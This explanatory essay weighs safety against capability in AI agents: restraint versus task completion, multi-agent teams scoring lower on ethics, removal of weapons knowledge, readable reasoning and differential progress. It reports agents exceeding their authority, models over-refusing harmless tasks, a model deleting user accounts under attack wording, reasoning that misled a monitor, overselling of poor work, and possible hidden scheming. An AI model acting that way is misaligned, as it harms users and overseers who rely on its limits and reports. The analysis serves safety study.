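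Restraint can still leave a task unfinished when no narrow tool exists. Suppose an agent can complete 95 of 100 tasks if it ignores the limits on its authority, but only 80 within them. Restraint lowers its completion score by 15 points without reducing its ability, since it could do the other 15 tasks with permission. If it asks and users agree in ten cases, it will complete 90. Some customers may still prefer an agent that finishes without asking, so restraint can reduce revenue until such an agent causes a problem.

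Li and Zhao go further and call the alignment tax on agents an artefact of scoring refusals. They argue that a single score makes refusing look safe and finishing the task look unsafe, although an agent could do the task within its authority. They are right that safety and usefulness need not conflict, but scoring can't explain all the losses they describe. In another study they cite, models trained to resist hidden instructions failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. The trained models were also easier to attack with wording that their training had not covered. In one set of attacks, one of these models deleted user accounts 78% of the time when given a request that the original model refused.

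Li and Zhao recommend moving the protection outside the model. A separate program would hold a list of what the user has authorised and check each action against it, then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person. The developer would no longer need the training that made the model refuse harmless work, so the change could improve both safety and usefulness. But the program could also block legitimate actions by mistake, and it is hard to specify in advance exactly what an open-ended task permits. Their position paper interprets earlier studies and doesn't test such a system against a trained model.

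Its claim that training can't teach a model restraint is probably too strong. The argument is that the limits of the agent's authority don't appear in the text the model reads, but a developer can often put them there. In Anthropic's replays of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, described earlier, a notice that access was not permitted made the model much less likely to continue, but didn't stop it reliably enough to make an outside check unnecessary.

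### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly divide large tasks among several agents, often copies of the same model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group may lack safety properties that each of its members has. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic showing that a team can score higher than a single agent on business goals while behaving worse.

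They used twelve tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. In ten of them, agents wrote consulting proposals for situations based on enforcement actions by US federal agencies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal Countrywide Financial had once pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, agents built software, one program to recommend news articles and another to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than a single agent, on scales from 0 to 1.

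| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused more of the consulting requests than teams did, and refusals scored high on ethics and low on business. But refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap for Opus 4.1. When Shen and colleagues compared only the proposals that engaged with the request, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher on ethics on the original 1-to-7 scale. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

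The gap varied by model. It nearly closed on two kinds of task with Opus 4.5 but didn't change on the news task. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team. GPT-5-mini was worse at business goals in a team because it struggled to follow the procedures for working with other agents.

Transcripts suggest two reasons teams behaved worse. A manager agent divided the work into narrow parts and often left out the ethical limits, so the agents doing each part didn't consider them. Agents that did raise concerns had little influence. In the consulting tasks, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

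### What the business score measures

A higher business score in these experiments doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. The follow-up study by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, makes this easy to see, because it gives the exact targets for the sepsis task. The test has 100 patients, of whom 28 have sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The safety goal is to catch at least 95% of cases, which means treating at least 27 patients. Even a program that identified every case perfectly would then have an average cost of:

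(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The business goal is an average of $1,000 or less, which allows only 14 treatments. Any program that meets it leaves at least half of the sepsis patients untreated. A team can do better on cost just by treating fewer people, without being better at recognising sepsis. Safety conflicts with the budget here, but greater ability would help with both, since a program that recognises sepsis more accurately wastes less money on healthy patients.

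Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. On the sepsis task, teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at about 3 points. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 in the earlier study therefore did not start a steady trend, and a single agent's good behaviour is a poor guide to how a team will behave.

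Much of the gap on the sepsis task seems to come from no agent taking responsibility for the whole system. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have exaggerated the link between these behaviours and performance, although it had to quote evidence for every label. The link was weaker on the news task.

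Asking the agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write a document of safety requirements. This brought teams close to the behaviour of single agents in most cases, though Opus 4.6 still fell about 8 points short on the news task.

Testing a finished product is ordinary good engineering, so it might also catch faults unrelated to safety. If it does, safety and capability would improve together in real projects. These two tasks can't show such a gain, because their business scores fall almost automatically as their safety scores rise.

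### Removing dangerous knowledge

Safety conflicts with capability most clearly when a developer wants a model not to know something. Removing a model's ability to explain how to make a biological weapon deliberately makes it less capable. General progress usually works against this goal, since the more capable models in *Safetywashing* knew much more that would be useful for biological weapons.

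Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes three ways to limit a model's dangerous knowledge. The first, from August 2025, filters information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining text. The second, from December 2025, concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model's weights, which the developer can remove after training. The third, from July 2026, puts knowledge with both good and harmful uses into separate modules that the developer can switch on or off.

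The side effects depend on how cleanly a method separates dangerous knowledge from related knowledge. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the original model gets 80% of them right. Fifty questions require the dangerous knowledge, and another 150 cover legitimate biology. After the removal, the model can only guess at the dangerous questions, so its accuracy on them falls to 25%. Its accuracy on legitimate biology falls to 70%, and its other scores don't change.

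| Questions | Number | Right before | Right after | Effect on total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | 50 | 40 | 12.5 | −2.75 points |
| Legitimate biology | 150 | 120 | 105 | −1.5 points |
| Everything else | 800 | 640 | 640 | 0 |

The alignment tax on the whole test is 4.25 points, of which the developer intended 2.75. The other 1.5 points are a side effect, and they understate the harm to a biology student, who sees a drop of 10 points. A developer should therefore report the two losses separately and test neighbouring subjects in detail, because a general test with few biology questions could miss the damage completely.

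Modules could partly resolve the conflict. A developer could leave a module on for approved vaccine researchers and switch it off for everyone else. The ability would still exist, but fewer people could use it. Most customers would lose little, and the developer would mainly lose sales to people who work in the affected fields but don't have approval.

Developers can also leave the knowledge in place and screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic reports that a prototype of its classifiers withstood over 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards on a wide range of questions. Newer versions rarely refuse harmless requests but need a moderate amount of extra computing. Screening avoids the loss of ability, but it protects only the developer's own service. Anyone who obtained the model's weights could run it without the screen, whereas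 knowledge that was never in the weights would be harder to recover.

### Keeping reasoning readable

Developers check models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but having to reason in writing may limit a model. At each step the model outputs only one word or part of a word, although its internal state consists of thousands of numbers. A design that passed those numbers directly to the next step could carry more information and might reason better, but people could not read its reasoning. Researchers call such unreadable reasoning neuralese.

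In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says that current models are less likely to be secretly pursuing their own goals because they lack neuralese and large memory stores that people can't inspect. He expects at least one of these to arrive before AI fully automates AI research, and would then worry much more about hidden scheming.

If neuralese does improve reasoning, developers who keep their models' reasoning readable will give up some capability. Comparing one model before and after a safety fix would not reveal this loss, because the loss is relative to a different model the developer could have built. Commercial pressure to use neuralese would also be hard to resist, because customers can see better answers immediately, while the benefit of readable reasoning may only appear when it exposes a serious problem.

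Some evidence suggests that keeping a model's reasoning readable does little harm to performance in present designs. According to Anthropic, researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its written reasoning, and its performance didn't get worse. If the exact wording had been carrying hidden information that the model needed, paraphrasing should have lowered its performance. The result concerns one model from early 2025, and longer reinforcement learning might change how later models use their written reasoning.

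Readable reasoning isn't always accurate, either. Another Anthropic study found that reasoning models don't always put what they are thinking into words. In the PyPI incident described earlier, Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of the monitors. The safety benefit of readable text is limited, which makes it harder to say how much performance a developer should give up for it.

### Is it good if safety research speeds up capability?

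Researchers disagree about whether to welcome safety methods that also make models more capable. The main argument in favour, which Lightman and colleagues made for process supervision, is that developers will use such methods. If a method reduces performance, only the most careful companies might use it.

Greenblatt's account of overselling suggests another argument in favour. If part of a model's ability goes into making poor work look good, people need a more capable model to get the same useful work. He thinks the risks depend mostly on underlying ability, so fixing this would let people get more useful work, possibly including safety research, from a less dangerous model.

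The forum post *a note about differential technological development* rejects the common defence that such methods advance alignment more than capability. Its author thinks most research of this kind does more harm than good because the scarce resource is serial time, meaning time for research in which each step depends on the one before. Hiring more people doesn't make that research much faster.

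For example, suppose that someone will build a dangerous system in ten years, and that making it safe will take twelve years of research that must be done in sequence, plus a lot of work that many people could do in parallel. A new method completes a fifth of the parallel work but brings the dangerous system forward by six months. Measured by the amount of work completed, the method has helped safety more than capability. But the shortfall in time for the sequential research has grown from two years to two and a half. The method would have reduced the shortfall only if it had shortened that research by more than six months.

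The conclusion depends on what would have happened otherwise and on quantities that nobody can measure well, including how much safety research has to happen in sequence. If a company would have found the same method a month later for commercial reasons, publishing it now brings the dangerous system forward by a month at most, but the safety benefit also arrives only a month sooner. The discussion of the note includes a warning about motivated reasoning, since people who can't measure the net effect of their work will tend to decide that it is good.

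In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt takes a position between these two. He thinks faster progress in capability is generally bad, and that safety researchers should avoid fixing faults that companies will soon fix themselves, such as models overselling their work in ordinary software engineering. He recommends they work on conceptual research and other tasks that are very hard to check, where commercial pressure is weaker. He also sees promise in persuading companies to shift some effort from pure capability research to making models less sloppy, which would improve the models without adding to the total effort. He isn't confident about where to draw the line, because companies may also neglect faults that hurt their own sales. He thinks it would very likely be catastrophic if nobody ever fixed those faults and people then handed safety research over to AI.
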